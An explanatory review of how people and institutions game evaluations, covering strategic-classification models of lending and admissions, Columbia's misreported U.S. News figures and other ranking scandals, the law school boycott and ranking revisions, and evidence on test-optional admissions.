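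Half the applicants for a bank loan would repay it as they are, and they can either do nothing or pay 5 to look even better. The other half would not repay, and they can either fake their data at a cost of 1 or truly improve at a cost of 5. A loan is worth 50 to any applicant. The bank gains 10 from a loan that is repaid and loses 50 on one that isn't. A bank can be moderate or strict. In the basic version, moderate banks cannot detect faking, while strict banks reject fakers but also turn away good applicants who have done nothing extra.

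| Version of the model | Banks | Applicants who would repay | Applicants who would not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate banks cannot detect faking | All become strict | All pay to look better | All fake, and banks reject them |
| Moderate banks detect all faking | All become moderate | Do nothing extra | All truly improve |
| Strict banks tell people they reject how to qualify | About 65% strict, after an even start | All pay to look better | All truly improve |

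In the basic version, banks end up lending to everyone who would repay and nobody else. A bank that looked only at its error rate would see nothing wrong, though every good customer spends effort on a signal that adds nothing. The one-round game has the same wasted effort, but here nobody chose it. It came about because strict banks did better than moderate ones and other banks copied them.

The version in which banks explain their rejections can also cycle. If most banks start out moderate and most weak applicants are improving, faking is worthwhile and spreads. Banks then become stricter, applicants go back to improving, and strict banks lose so many good customers that they relax again. Couto and colleagues consider this cycle better for everyone than the basic version, though only some starting points lead to it.

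Adapting faster than the people it scores can leave an evaluator worse off. Suppose 85% of applicants would repay and a good loan earns the bank 20. The game can then settle in the strict ending, where banks earn 17 per applicant, or in a moderate one, where they earn 9.5. In the moderate ending, all banks are moderate, good applicants do nothing extra and weak applicants fake their way in. This happens from 30% of starting points when banks adapt as fast as applicants, and from 52% when banks adapt five times as fast. Strict banks lose good customers who have not yet learned to dress up their applications, and fast banks relax before those customers learn.

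Couto and colleagues point out that this only partly agrees with Zrnic and colleagues, whose fast evaluator did at least as well as a slow one in their examples. Both find that applicants can gain from facing a fast evaluator, but they differ on whether speed helps the evaluator, perhaps because applicants in one model think ahead and in the other only copy success. Couto and colleagues prove which outcomes are stable, and the percentages come from running the equations from 8,000 starting points. They have no lending records to compare the percentages with. Their banks can also lend to anyone who qualifies, whereas a selective college has limited places.

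### Gaming that moves to an earlier stage

Applicants who respond to a new rule may change what they do years before they apply. *Gaming a Selective Admissions System* (Lee and Suen, 2021) models students who compete first for a selective high school and then for a university. High-ability students always get a high score on an entrance examination, while low-ability students get one only if they pay for tutoring, which costs some families less than others. In the basic model the high schools teach nothing, so a selective school is only a label. The university sees that label and the score from its own examination.

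Suppose there are 1,000 students, 400 of them able, with 300 places at the selective school and 200 at the university. Tutoring costs the same at both stages, and its cost is spread evenly among students from zero to the full value of a university place. Lee and Suen's equations then give the following results.

| | University uses its own examination | University drops it |
|---|---|---|
| Low-ability students who pay for tutoring before high school | 116 | 200 |
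| Chance of a university place for a high scorer from the selective school | 53% | 67% (no score needed) |
| Chance for a high scorer from the other school | 19% | None |
| Able students among the 200 the university admits | 155 | 133 |

When the university keeps its examination, the 116 students pay for tutoring at both stages. High scorers from the selective school are no more likely to be able than high scorers from the other school, yet the university admits them at nearly three times the rate. Equal treatment would not last, because if attending the selective school brought no advantage, nobody would pay for tutoring to get in, the school would fill up with able students, and the university would start to prefer them. That preference attracts students who get in through tutoring, until the high scorers from both schools are equally able on average.

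Gaming continues when the university drops its examination. The label becomes worth more, so more families pay for tutoring to get it, and the university admits 22 fewer able students. Lee and Suen prove that this happens generally in their model, and that the whole loss comes from the extra tutoring at the earlier stage. They also prove that adding places can increase gaming, although some American commentators recommend larger classes at top universities as a cure for it. With 250 university places instead of 200, the number who pay for tutoring rises from 116 to 139, because a high score now gives a better chance of getting in.

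Outside the theorems, the support for these results is anecdotal. Hong Kong went from two publicly funded universities before 1991 to nine by 2021, and fewer students competed for the places, but the tutoring industry boomed in the 1990s and stayed strong. That fits the prediction, though other things changed over those years. The model also assumes that the university cares only about ability and that gaming is pure waste. If tutoring taught something, or if a selective school gave its pupils a better education, more gaming would not mean an equally large loss. Lee and Suen do show, however, that their main results still hold when the school does some teaching.

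### Universities that compete for the same students

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner cite proofs that several evaluators who all refit at once can still settle on stable rules, if none of them moves the shared population too much. In *The Impact of Competition on Outcomes of Score-Based College Admissions*, Bentley, Sen and Ziani (2026) study two universities that use the same noisy test score. The feedback comes from students' enrolment choices, since most students with two offers choose the university with the higher cutoff. Students in this model never game the score.

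Suppose 1,000 students clear both universities' cutoffs and 90% of them prefer the more selective university. A university whose cutoff is slightly below its rival's enrols 100 of them, plus the few who clear only the lower cutoff. If it raises its cutoff to slightly above its rival's, it enrols 900. Bentley and colleagues prove that in such cases a university can increase both the number and the quality of its students by raising its cutoff.

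A better test can have the opposite effect. In one of their examples, academic ability makes up 90% of what the first university wants and 50% of what its rival wants, and each sets a standard that about 16% of applicants truly meet. As the test measures academic ability more closely, the first university can trust the score more, so it needs a lower cutoff to enforce the same standard. By their formula, its cutoff drops below its rival's once academic ability makes up more than about 68% of what the test measures. The first university's share of the students admitted to both then falls from 90% to 10%, even though the test now better measures what it wants.

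Bentley and colleagues assume, but do not test, that students prefer selectivity for its own sake, and their theorems depend on this. Their plots come from formulas and simulation, not admissions data. They also keep the rival's cutoff fixed while the first university moves. A rival that had just lost 800 students would probably raise its own cutoff the next year, and they do not work out where that would end.

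## How have colleges gamed the rankings that score them?

Besides raising its cutoff to look more attractive, a university can raise its rank by changing the figures it sends to the ranker. The best-documented American example is Columbia University, which entered the U.S. News ranking in 18th place in 1988 and tied with Harvard and MIT for second in the 2022 edition, published in September 2021.

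### How a mathematician checked Columbia's figures

Thaddeus, a mathematics professor at Columbia, wondered why no other leading university had climbed so far in the U.S. News ranking. In *An Investigation of the Facts Behind Columbia’s U.S. News Ranking* (2022), he compared the figures Columbia had sent to U.S. News with figures it had published or filed elsewhere.

Class size made up 8% of the U.S. News ranking. U.S. News sorted classes into five size bands and gave more credit for smaller ones, but did not publish how much more. Columbia reported that 82.5% of its undergraduate classes had fewer than 20 students, the highest figure in the top 100. Most leading universities publish a Common Data Set, a standard form that lets outsiders check such claims. Columbia prepared two of these forms but did not publish them.

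Thaddeus therefore counted the classes himself. Columbia's online directory lists every class with its enrolment, and the Internet Archive keeps the listings for past semesters. He left out laboratory sections, reading courses and the other types that the Common Data Set excludes. The Common Data Set also counts a class only if at least one undergraduate takes it, and he could not apply that rule because the directory doesn't show who is enrolled. But 3,798 classes were at levels that undergraduates normally take, and only 939 were graduate classes that they might have joined. Counting either all or none of the 939 gave a range of 62.7% to 66.9%. Even if undergraduates had joined every small graduate class and no large one, the figure would have been only 69.1%.

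The share of faculty who work full-time was easier to check, because universities must report the numbers to the federal government. Columbia told U.S. News that it had 1,601 full-time and 173 part-time faculty outside medicine, but told the government that it had 1,583 and 1,662. By convention a part-time teacher counts as a third of a full-time one, so the full-time share was 96.5% using the U.S. News figures and 74.1% using the government figures. The lower share would have been the lowest in the top 100. U.S. News excludes a few small groups that the government counts, but Thaddeus thought they were far too small to explain a difference of nearly 1,500 part-time teachers.

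| Figure | Weight in the ranking | Columbia's report to U.S. News | Thaddeus's estimate | Columbia's later figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes with under 20 students | 8% (all class sizes) | 82.5% | 62.7–66.9% | 57% |
| Full-time faculty with the highest degree usual in their field | 3% | 100% | At most 96% | 95.3% |
| Faculty who are full-time | 1% | 96.5% | 74.1% | No correction in its 2022 statement |
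| Students per faculty member | 1% | 6 | 8 to 11 | No correction in its 2022 statement |

Every discrepancy favoured Columbia. Together these four figures carried 13% of the ranking.

Another 10% of the score depended on spending per student, and the dispute here is over how Columbia classified its spending. Columbia told the government that it spent $3.1 billion on instruction in 2019–20, more than Harvard, Yale and Princeton combined. Its own financial statements for that year show about $2 billion for instruction and educational administration and $1.2 billion for patient care, a category missing from the government filing. The totals in the two documents agree to the dollar. U.S. News counted instruction in full but scaled down research spending by the undergraduate share of the student body, so for Columbia a dollar of research counted only a third as much as a dollar of instruction.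 Thaddeus concedes that the government's categories fit a large medical centre badly. Medical students do learn from watching patients being treated, but Columbia's clinical faculty handled over 3,500 patient visits a year for each medical student. New York University, which also runs a large medical operation, kept patient care out of instruction and ranked 29th for financial resources, while Columbia ranked 9th.

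Thaddeus (2022) added a second case, Columbia's online master's programmes in engineering, which U.S. News had ranked first for five years running. Columbia reported that 88.7% of their classes had under 10 students. It had listed online students in separate small sections, such as a section of five alongside a robotics class of 101, although both groups had the same lectures, exams and teaching assistants. Columbia could have split the sections further and reported even smaller classes without changing anything for the students.

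### From No. 2 to No. 18

Columbia at first said it stood by its data, according to a March 2022 post on TaxProf Blog, which collects news about legal education. In June the university announced a review and declined to submit data that year, saying it could not finish checking by the 1 July deadline. A week after the deadline, U.S. News removed Columbia from its 2022 list because the university had failed to substantiate some of its figures.

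In Columbia University's *Provost Mary Boyce Announces Release of Two Common Data Sets* (2022), released on 9 September, the provost admitted that Columbia had relied on "outdated and/or incorrect methodologies" for class size and faculty degrees. The new figure for small classes, 57%, was below Thaddeus's range. This doesn't show that his range was too high, because the new figure covers a later semester and he had noticed that classes were growing. For faculty degrees, Columbia said it had applied its own appointment requirements instead of the Common Data Set's definition. It did not say that anyone had meant to deceive. ConsumerAffairs noted in 2025 that the university had still not addressed allegations about three other measures.

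Three days later U.S. News ranked Columbia No. 18, without a submission from the university. The sixteen-place fall is therefore a poor measure of how much the wrong figures had raised its rank. The fall probably reflects both more accurate numbers and the way U.S. News fills in missing data. In BestColleges' *Columbia Loses No. 2 Spot in College Ranking. Now What?*, Colin Diver, a former president of Reed College, had predicted a fall for the second reason alone, saying that U.S. News had often assumed values 15% below the average of a college's peers. Thaddeus dismissed the new position as readily as the old one, telling a reporter that it would be ridiculous to call Columbia the 18th best university in the country (Hetzner, 2022, *Columbia University ranking scandal raises questions*).

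Former students sued, arguing that the false figures had enticed them to enrol and let Columbia overcharge them. In June 2025 the university agreed to pay $9 million. The settlement, which needed a judge's approval, covered about 22,000 undergraduates who attended between autumn 2016 and spring 2022. Columbia denied wrongdoing, Stempel reported for Reuters. The New York Times, in an estimate reproduced by TaxProf Blog (2025), put the payout at about $273 each after lawyers' fees if every student claimed. A year's tuition was about $65,000 by then.

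### Temple, Emory and Claremont McKenna

Unlike Columbia, some institutions have admitted to deliberate falsification. Temple University announced in 2018 that its business school had knowingly sent U.S. News false data about its online MBA. The school had claimed, for example, that every entering student had taken the GMAT, a business school admission test, when only about a fifth had. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) reported that Temple ousted the dean, paid $700,000 to settle with the US Department of Education without admitting liability, and put its total costs at $17 million. A federal jury convicted the former dean, Moshe Porat, of fraud in 2021, and a judge sentenced him to 14 months in prison.

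In two earlier cases, both made public in 2012, colleges misreported undergraduate test scores. Claremont McKenna, a liberal arts college in California, announced that a senior admissions officer had been inflating its SAT figures since 2005, typically by 10 to 20 points. Emory University in Atlanta found that its staff had reported the scores of admitted students instead of enrolled students for more than a decade. Admitted students score higher on average because many of the strongest enroll elsewhere. Emory had also overstated how many of its students came from the top tenth of their high school class.

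| Institution | What it misreported | Length of time | Apparent effect on rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claremont McKenna | SAT scores | About 6 years | Small, since the scores rose only slightly |
| Emory | SAT and ACT scores, class standing | More than 10 years | None in the last two years, by U.S. News's calculation |
| Temple's online MBA | GMAT participation and other admissions data | At least 4 years | Helped it to No. 1 |
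| Columbia | Class size, faculty degrees | At least the 2021 submission | Unknown |

Emory apparently took a serious risk for more than a decade and gained almost nothing, partly because test scores carried a modest weight and the distortion was small. Temple's false claim of full test participation mattered much more, because a specialised ranking compares fewer programmes on fewer measures and gives full credit for test scores to schools that report full participation.

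Insiders exposed the misreported figures at Columbia, Emory and Claremont McKenna. At Emory, a new dean of admissions noticed the discrepancy. Thaddeus, a Columbia professor, found a substantial discrepancy in every Columbia figure he could compare with another source, but he had picked Columbia because its rise in the rankings looked odd. Nobody has checked a random sample of submissions, so these cases don't show how many other colleges misreport.

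### Manoeuvres within the rules

A college can benefit from a ranking without misreporting anything if the ranker's definitions leave out data that would hurt it. U.S. News left students who had transferred in from another college out of its graduation rates. More than 30% of Columbia's incoming undergraduates in autumn 2020 were transfers, the highest share at any private university of its type. Of the transfer students who entered in 2012–13, 85% graduated within six years, compared with 96% of other students. Counting both groups gives a rate of 92%, which would have moved Columbia from 6th place to 26th on that measure. Thaddeus found nothing inaccurate in these figures. Graduation rates counted for 22.6% of the ranking, so Columbia may have gained more from the exclusion of transfer students than from the figures it reported incorrectly.

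The definition also removes a reason to look after transfer students, and Columbia gave them less generous financial aid. It is unclear whether the ranking caused this. Columbia's School of General Studies, which enrols most of the transfer students, is older than the ranking, and Thaddeus says that cause and effect are hard to prove.

Colleges can raise their share of small classes, those with under 20 students, without reducing the average class size. Suppose 100 students are split into four classes of 25, none of which counts as small. If the college caps three classes at 19 and lets the fourth grow to 43, 75% of its classes are small, and the average class still has 25 students. But the average student now sits in a class of 29, because more students are in the big one. Thaddeus gives an extreme example of 90 classes of 5 and 10 classes of 500, where 90% of classes are small but nearly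 everyone is in a lecture hall. He suggests reporting the size of the class that contains the median enrolment, which was around 40 at Columbia.

Catherine Watt, who had worked on institutional data at Clemson University in South Carolina, told a conference in 2009 that Clemson had trimmed classes of 20 to 25 students to 18 or 19 and let classes that were already large grow. She also said its officials had rated all other universities below average in the peer survey. Clemson, which had risen from 38th to 22nd among public universities in seven years, denied any unethical conduct. Northeastern University in Boston capped many classes at 19 as part of a longer campaign to raise its rank, and climbed from 162nd in 1996 to 49th by 2013.

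These rises are often cited as proof that gaming works, but both universities were also spending more and recruiting stronger students, so nobody knows how much the caps contributed. In 2014, Gnolek, Falciano and Kuncl of the University of Rochester rebuilt the U.S. News formula to find out what would move their own university, then ranked in the 30s. They concluded that small adjustments hardly matter, and that a change of up to four places for a university in the top 40 is noise. Gaining about two places through better faculty pay and more spending on students would have cost Rochester roughly $112 million a year. By that estimate, most manoeuvres on a single measure would have effects too small to distinguish from noise. But a dean is unlikely to dismiss a four-place fall on the front page as noise, and manoeuvres cost much less than $112 million.

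Applicants mostly notice this gaming through the flood of letters inviting them to apply. Suppose a college admits 2,000 of 20,000 applicants. If its mailings attract another 5,000 people with no real chance, its acceptance rate drops from 10% to 8%, and those people's families have paid fees or filled in forms for nothing. Colleges can buy names for these mailings cheaply. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2019 that the College Board, which owns the SAT, was selling test-takers' names to colleges for 47 cents each.

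The clearest evidence comes from admissions records that a lawsuit forced Harvard to disclose. The economists Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom found that Harvard encouraged many students to apply who had effectively no chance of getting in, especially African American students. The number of African American applicants rose sharply from the class of 2009 onwards, mainly among those with lower SAT scores, but their share of admitted students barely changed. This shows that Harvard did encourage such applications, but not that it did so to improve its ranking. A college might also recruit widely to find talented students who would never have thought of applying, or to make its admission rates look similar across races.

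Lowering the acceptance rate did little to raise a college's U.S. News ranking directly. In its last years in the formula, the acceptance rate counted for a little over 1% of the score, so improving it by one standard deviation helped about one-eighteenth as much as improving reputation by one standard deviation. U.S. News removed it in 2018. Colleges have kept soliciting applications since, which suggests that they value a low acceptance rate apart from the ranking, as a sign of prestige to families and trustees.

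Colleges can also gain from how they interpret the ranking's instructions. The rules for the student-faculty ratio say to include graduate students in departments that also teach undergraduates. Thaddeus found that all of the top ten universities appeared to leave them out, and that the ratio at Johns Hopkins fell from 10:1 to 7:1 in a single year. When most of the leading universities depart from a rule in the same way, their order relative to one another hardly changes, much as in the example where every applicant could buy 20 points. But less prestigious universities that followed the rule looked worse by comparison.

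### How the ranking reshaped law schools

Gaming is only one of the ways rankings affect schools. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder spent years interviewing law school deans, professors and admissions staff for a 2007 article, *Rankings and Reactivity*, and a 2016 book, *Engines of Anxiety*. They use "reactivity" as the general term for people changing what they do because someone is measuring them.

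They describe two mechanisms. The first is commensuration, the conversion of different qualities into one scale. A law school that trains public defenders for its own state and one that supplies Wall Street firms become No. 80 and No. 12 on the same list, which doesn't show what makes the first distinctive. The second is the self-fulfilling prophecy. Two schools may differ by a trivial amount in the formula, but if one appears five places higher, it attracts stronger applicants and better marks in the next reputation survey, and after some years the gap is real. Similarly, Bastedo and Bowman, who study higher education, found in 2010 that an undergraduate college's published rank affected its later peer assessments even after they allowed for changes in its performance. Thaddeus makes the same complaint about the peer survey, which accounts for 20% of the ranking.

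The interviews suggest that the rankings changed how law schools spent money and what their staff did. Schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high scores on the LSAT, the law school admission test. Careers staff spent more time tracing graduates to record that they had jobs, and less time helping them find jobs. Some schools admitted weaker applicants to part-time programmes because U.S. News counted only full-time students' scores. After U.S. News began counting part-time students too, schools could still admit people as second-year transfers, whose LSAT scores did not count.

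This is a simple example of the feedback loop, but some of the changes are not gaming in the sense used here. A school that pays to attract students with high LSAT scores does enrol students with higher scores. Its idea of a good class has changed, which is closer to Campbell's worry about harm to the thing measured. The evidence is limited because interviews can't show how much money moved, and deans who have cut need-based aid have a reason to blame a magazine. Law schools may also be an extreme case because one ranker dominates their field. Business schools have several competing rankings, and Sauder and Espeland found that this weakened the influence of each one.

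### The boycott

In November 2022 the law schools at Yale and Harvard announced that they would stop cooperating with U.S. News. About 40 law schools eventually joined them, and medical schools followed. According to BestColleges' *Here Are the Colleges That Have Dropped Out of U.S. News Rankings*, they complained, among other things, that the rankings put too much emphasis on grades and test scores and too little on need-based aid and loan forgiveness. Yale also objected that the formula discounted graduates whom a school paid to work in public-interest jobs.

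U.S. News was able to keep ranking the law schools that boycotted it because the American Bar Association makes every accredited law school publish its admissions, employment and bar examination figures. The boycott did lead the publisher to drop measures that only the schools could supply, such as spending per student, and to change the weights. The weight of the reputation survey of academics fell from 25% to 12.5%, and that of employment rose from 14% to 33%. Yale remained first, tied with Stanford.

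U.S. News also began to give full credit for school-funded fellowships, after Yale complained that it discounted them. It had done so because some schools were hiring their own graduates to raise their employment rates. A legal aid fellowship and a make-work job in the law library can look the same in the data, so any weight U.S. News gives them will either penalize schools for the first or reward them for the second.

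Columbia's law and medical schools joined the boycott, and in June 2023 its undergraduate schools left too. The Hill's *Columbia University no longer submitting data to US News college ranking* quotes the university's concern about the "outsized influence" of rankings on applicants. Columbia had just fallen sixteen places, so its criticism may partly reflect resentment. But it also began to publish the Common Data Sets that it had kept private, and an outside firm reviewed how it compiled them, which made its figures easier to check than when it was ranked No. 2.

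Few undergraduate colleges followed Yale Law School in withholding data from U.S. News. In 2025, 79% of the more than 1,700 ranked institutions returned their data, slightly more than the year before, as did 99 of the top 100 national universities, according to ConsumerAffairs. Undergraduate colleges have less freedom to leave than Yale Law School, which would attract the best applicants even if nobody ranked it. Michael Luca and Jonathan Smith estimated in 2013 that rising one place in U.S. News brings a college about 1% more applications, and that the effect disappears when the magazine lists colleges alphabetically. Students themselves attach less importance to rankings. In a poll cited by Higher Ed Dive, 58% of final-year pupils looking at colleges had considered rankings, but only 5% thought they knew where their first choice stood.

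### How U.S. News changed its rule

In its largest revision, in September 2023, U.S. News dropped class size, faculty degrees, high-school class standing, alumni giving and the share of graduates who borrow. Columbia had admitted to misreporting the first two. In Frankel and Kartik's terms, U.S. News reduced the weight on data that colleges could manipulate, in this case to zero. It could instead have audited class sizes, which Thaddeus had shown one person can do with a course directory. Removing a measure takes less work, but the ranking no longer reflects class size for families who care about it, and a college that had honestly kept its classes small no longer gets credit for doing so.

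The ranking dropped these measures and gave more weight to results that outside bodies record. It added graduation rates for first-generation college students, the share of graduates who earn more than a typical high-school graduate and, for research universities, citation counts. The top of the list barely changed, but the University of Texas at San Antonio rose 92 places to 280th, far more than Clemson had gained from years of capping class sizes.

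Kelchen notes that U.S. News still took faculty salaries, student-faculty ratios and the share of faculty working full time mainly from the colleges. For colleges that would not supply these figures, it used federal data, which were a year older and counted a broader group of staff, including some who rarely teach undergraduates. He expected college data offices to work out which source made their college look better. Choosing between sources gives colleges a way to game the rankings, although a smaller one than making up a number.

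Any method of estimating missing data can reward some colleges for withholding it or penalize others. Diver says U.S. News used to assign colleges that didn't report a figure a value 15% below their peers' average. If the average was 100, a college whose true figure was 95 lost by not reporting, and a college at 80 gained. A generous estimate would let weak colleges hide, while a harsh one punishes colleges that object on principle, as Reed found when its rank dropped after it stopped cooperating. Federal data avoid this problem where they are available. In 2023, U.S. News put further pressure on colleges to report by discarding the peer ratings submitted by any college that had not returned the statistical survey.

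The peer survey is the hardest part of the formula to defend. Its response rate fell from 68% in 1989 to 48% in 2009 and 30.8% in 2023, and Kelchen describes a long history of college leaders marking down their rivals. It still makes up 20% of a college's score. U.S. News argues that reputation captures things statistics miss, such as inventive teaching or a college's struggle to keep its accreditation. That is a reasonable case for including the survey, but a weaker one for giving it so much weight when administrators may know little about the colleges they rate beyond last year's rank.

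The publisher's general defence is stronger: a list with published weights gives families somewhere to start before they spend a very large sum. LaMont Jones, the managing editor for education, told The American Bazaar (*Princeton loses No. 1 spot after 15 years*, 2026) that the aim is to give families clear data on cost and return. The revisions have also changed the formula in ways critics asked for. A college that wants to rise now has to graduate more of its low-income students, and most, but not all, ways of doing that are improvements. Thaddeus predicts that universities will pass students who should have failed and reject brilliant but erratic applicants. He thinks no revision can rescue the ranking and recommends the government's College Scorecard and College Navigator sites, which compare colleges one measure at a time.

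In the current edition, published in September 2026, test scores still count for universities that report enough of them. In the 2025 edition, they had a weight of 5%. The Daily Northwestern (2025) explained that this weight moved to graduation rates for universities where under half of the two latest entering classes had reported scores. Test-optional colleges have published higher SAT averages without misreporting anything.

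The new "Earnings by Major" factor replaced graduate debt. It uses federal data to compare what a college's graduates earn four years after finishing with what graduates in similar subjects earn elsewhere. Comparing within subjects largely removes the incentive, which a simple average of salaries would have created, to close a drama department and expand computer science. A college still has an incentive to prefer applicants whose family connections will get them well-paid jobs. The federal data cover only students who received federal aid, which limits this incentive at the richest colleges but also means that the measure describes a minority of their graduates. In the first list to use the factor, Stevens Institute of Technology rose 21 places to 59th, Rowan University fell 22 to 191st, and Columbia tied with Dartmouth for 12th.

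## What did test-optional admissions do to the information in test scores?

A test-optional college sees only the scores its applicants choose to send. The policy was already spreading before the pandemic. *Test-Optional Admissions* (Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, 2024) reports that in 2019 a third of the 900-odd colleges on the Common Application, a form students can send to many colleges, did not require scores. After test centres closed in 2020, the share reached 95% for the 2021–22 admissions season.

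### Why nearly everyone should submit

Disclosure theory studies people who can show or hide a fact but cannot lie about it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that hiding a fact tends to fail when the other side treats silence as bad news.

Suppose a college has 500 applicants with identical grades, with 100 scoring 1100 on the test, 100 scoring 1200, and so on up to 1500. The college knows this distribution but sees only the scores applicants submit, so it assigns each applicant who doesn't submit one the average score of everyone who didn't.

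| Round | Silent applicants | Score the college assumes for them | Who would now do better by submitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | 1300 | Those with 1400 or 1500 |
| 2 | 1100, 1200 and 1300 | 1200 | Those with 1300 |
| 3 | 1100 and 1200 | 1150 | Those with 1200 |
| 4 | 1100 only | 1100 | Nobody |

Only applicants with 1100 have no reason to submit, so the college can infer that anyone who doesn't submit scored 1100. It learns as much as if it had required the test. Economists call this unravelling. Applicants who can follow the argument will submit at the start, so it doesn't need four actual rounds.

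But the argument assumes that every applicant has a score, and in 2020 many had none. Suppose that half the applicants at each score level could not take the test. The college would then assume a score of 1257 for applicants who submit none, because many of them could not take the test. Applicants who scored 1100 or 1200 would gain by withholding their scores, while those who scored 1300 or more would still submit. If only one applicant in ten could not take the test, only those who scored 1100 would gain by withholding.

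The argument also fails if the college can commit to not assuming the worst. Many colleges promised this, including the University of Southern California, which said that applicants without scores "will not be penalized". One way to keep such a promise is to give a silent applicant the score the college would expect from the rest of her application, ignoring her silence. In the example, that score is 1300 however many people hide theirs, so applicants with 1100 and 1200 stay silent and unravelling stops after the first round.

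### What applicants did at 50 colleges

In 2022–23, 43% of Common Application users sent scores, down from nearly 75% before the pandemic, according to Rutgers' *College applicants still aren’t submitting SAT, ACT scores at pre-pandemic levels*. Dessein, Frankel and Kartik, in *The Test-Optional Puzzle*, instead give 43% as the share who sent none. On either figure, many applicants sent no scores, so unravelling did not happen.

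The best evidence on which applicants withheld their scores comes from *Strategic Disclosure of Test Scores* (McManus, Howell and Hurwitz, 2023). Howell and Hurwitz work for the College Board, which owns the SAT, so the researchers could see scores that applicants had hidden from colleges. They matched the scores to 503,247 applications that about 276,000 American students sent to 50 mostly selective colleges for entry in autumn 2021. They left out students who had no SAT score or who reported an ACT result.

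Applicants whose scores were among the lowest for a college's enrolled students submitted them with fewer than half of their applications, while those at the 80th percentile or above submitted them with about 90%. From around the 25th percentile up, applicants submitted scores more often than not. Colleges usually publish the range from the 25th to the 75th percentile, so many applicants may simply have sent any score within or above it.

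Applicants also seem to have considered what a college would guess if they didn't submit a score. When their score was at a college's 25th percentile, students with B or B-minus grades submitted it about 75% of the time, compared with about 35% for students with A or A-plus grades. A college would expect a higher score than that from an A student and a lower one from a B student.

Applicants also paid attention to the wording of the policy. At colleges that stressed the value of scores, over 90% of applicants at or above the 40th percentile submitted theirs. At colleges that played scores down, only about 60% of applicants above the median did. This suggests that many applicants took the colleges at their word, though others apparently didn't. McManus and colleagues used the fall in foot traffic at local high schools to measure how far the pandemic had shut each area down. In the hardest-hit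 quarter of areas, applicants with fairly low scores (the second to fourth tenths) were 8 to 10 percentage points less likely to submit. Applicants who trusted the colleges would not have needed a closed test centre as an excuse for withholding their scores.

At 56% of the colleges, applicants in the lowest quarter for scores who withheld them had an admission rate at least three percentage points higher than those who submitted. In the top quarter, submitters had the advantage at 58% of the colleges. These rates aren't adjusted for grades or anything else, but they are hard to reconcile with colleges assuming the worst about applicants who withheld scores. It was easier for colleges to be generous that year, since every applicant had a plausible excuse for not submitting. We can't tell from the 2021 data whether colleges stayed as generous once the test centres reopened.

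The colleges lost information. Among enrolled students, those who had submitted scores averaged at the median of the college's earlier classes, and those who had withheld them averaged at the 19th percentile. In their first year, 28% of the withholders had a grade average below 3.0 (a B), compared with 21% of the submitters. A college could guess that the withholders were weaker on average, but it couldn't tell which of them needed help.

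Laboratory evidence supports the same conclusion. Chen and Jin (2025), in *Voluntary Report of Standardized Test Scores*, had subjects play applicants who decided whether to report a score to a school that had its own way of interpreting missing scores. Subjects with higher scores reported more often, and those whose school interpreted a missing score more favorably reported less often. Subjects only partly learned how the school interpreted missing scores.

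Chen and Jin then used a model of this behaviour to simulate admissions. If students knew exactly how the college interpreted a missing score, requiring the test gave both the best-prepared and the most diverse class, and ignoring scores gave the worst on both counts. When students were less well informed, some test-optional policies produced a more diverse class than requiring the test did. This happened because some applicants with stronger records underestimated the penalty for not reporting a score and lost places to applicants with weaker records who reported theirs. A college that explained its policy clearly would therefore lose the added diversity.

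### Which disadvantaged applicants gained?

At Dartmouth College, the mistakes seem to have hurt the people the policy was meant to help. Sacerdote, Staiger and Tine (2025), in *How Test Optional Policies in College Admissions Disproportionately Harm High Achieving Applicants*, found that high-achieving applicants from less advantaged backgrounds had a 10.2% chance of admission if they reported their scores and 2.9% if they did not. High-achieving applicants who would be the first in their family to attend college were 2.4 times as likely to be admitted if they reported their scores.

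NBER's *Test-Optional Policies and Disadvantaged Students* (2025) covers two years in which Dartmouth required test scores (2017 and 2018) and two in which it did not (2021 and 2022). In the optional years, some applicants had their scores sent when they took the test and later asked Dartmouth not to use them. The researchers could see these scores, so they could compare applicants who disclosed a score to the admissions office with applicants who had the same score but withheld it.

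Admissions officers at Dartmouth judge a score relative to the applicant's surroundings, so a 1400 means more from a school where the 75th-percentile score is 1200 than from one where it is 1400. Applicants seldom know this and see only the published range for the whole class. A student with a 1420 from a struggling school may conclude that her score is too low to send when it is the strongest part of her application. For applicants from more advantaged backgrounds, reporting a high score made much less difference, perhaps because officers already knew their schools.

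McManus and colleagues found only modest differences in disclosure between social groups, and no difference between first-generation applicants and others in how they responded to their score's position in a college's range. This is consistent with the Dartmouth result. If colleges read scores in context, a disadvantaged applicant ought to send some scores that a richer applicant would withhold, so groups that follow the same rule will not benefit equally.

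At Dartmouth, a very selective college, test scores predicted first-year grades about equally well for students of different incomes, and high school grades and class rank added little. Grades might add a good deal at a less selective college, where applicants' grades differ more. Applicants also chose whether to submit their scores instead of being assigned at random. Someone who withholds a 1450 may also have had less advice on the rest of her application, which could explain part of the gap between 2.9% and 10.2%. The gain from submitting is also what one applicant can expect while others withhold theirs. Dartmouth has a fixed number of places, so the advantage would shrink if every such applicant submitted.

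In *Test-Optional College Admissions*, Avery, Shi and Magouirk (2025) used data from the largest American application platform for 2018 to 2021. Underrepresented students did not apply to elite colleges at higher rates once tests became optional, though many advocates had hoped they would. Elite colleges still received many high-scoring applications, but they enrolled more students with high grades and lower scores, especially first-generation and lower-income students.

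So the policy probably helped disadvantaged applicants with excellent grades and modest scores, and hurt those from unfamiliar schools who had high scores but did not submit them. Avery and colleagues also found more high scorers enrolling at less selective colleges, and they worry about undermatching, which means attending a less selective college than one's record would allow. The pandemic changed much else in the same years, including how schools gave grades, so the study cannot isolate the policy's effect.

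### Why would a college prefer not to know?

Colleges usually say they make test scores optional to widen access. When the University of Michigan adopted a permanent test-optional policy in 2024, a vice provost said it showed a focus on "access to high-achieving students from all backgrounds". Two of the economists who wrote *The Test-Optional Puzzle* also wrote *Muddled Information*, and they take the effects of expensive test preparation seriously. But they and their coauthor Dessein find the access argument puzzling, because a college that thinks a low score is unfair to an applicant can see the score and disregard it.

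They prove that a college can reproduce the results of any test-optional policy while requiring scores from everyone. The college adds a box to tick for "I would have kept this back" and judges anyone who ticks it as the old rule judged applicants without scores. Every applicant faces the same choices and the same chances as before, so the same people apply, prepare equally hard and get in. With the extra scores, the college may be able to improve on the old policy. The result holds even if some families can buy test preparation and the college cannot see which.

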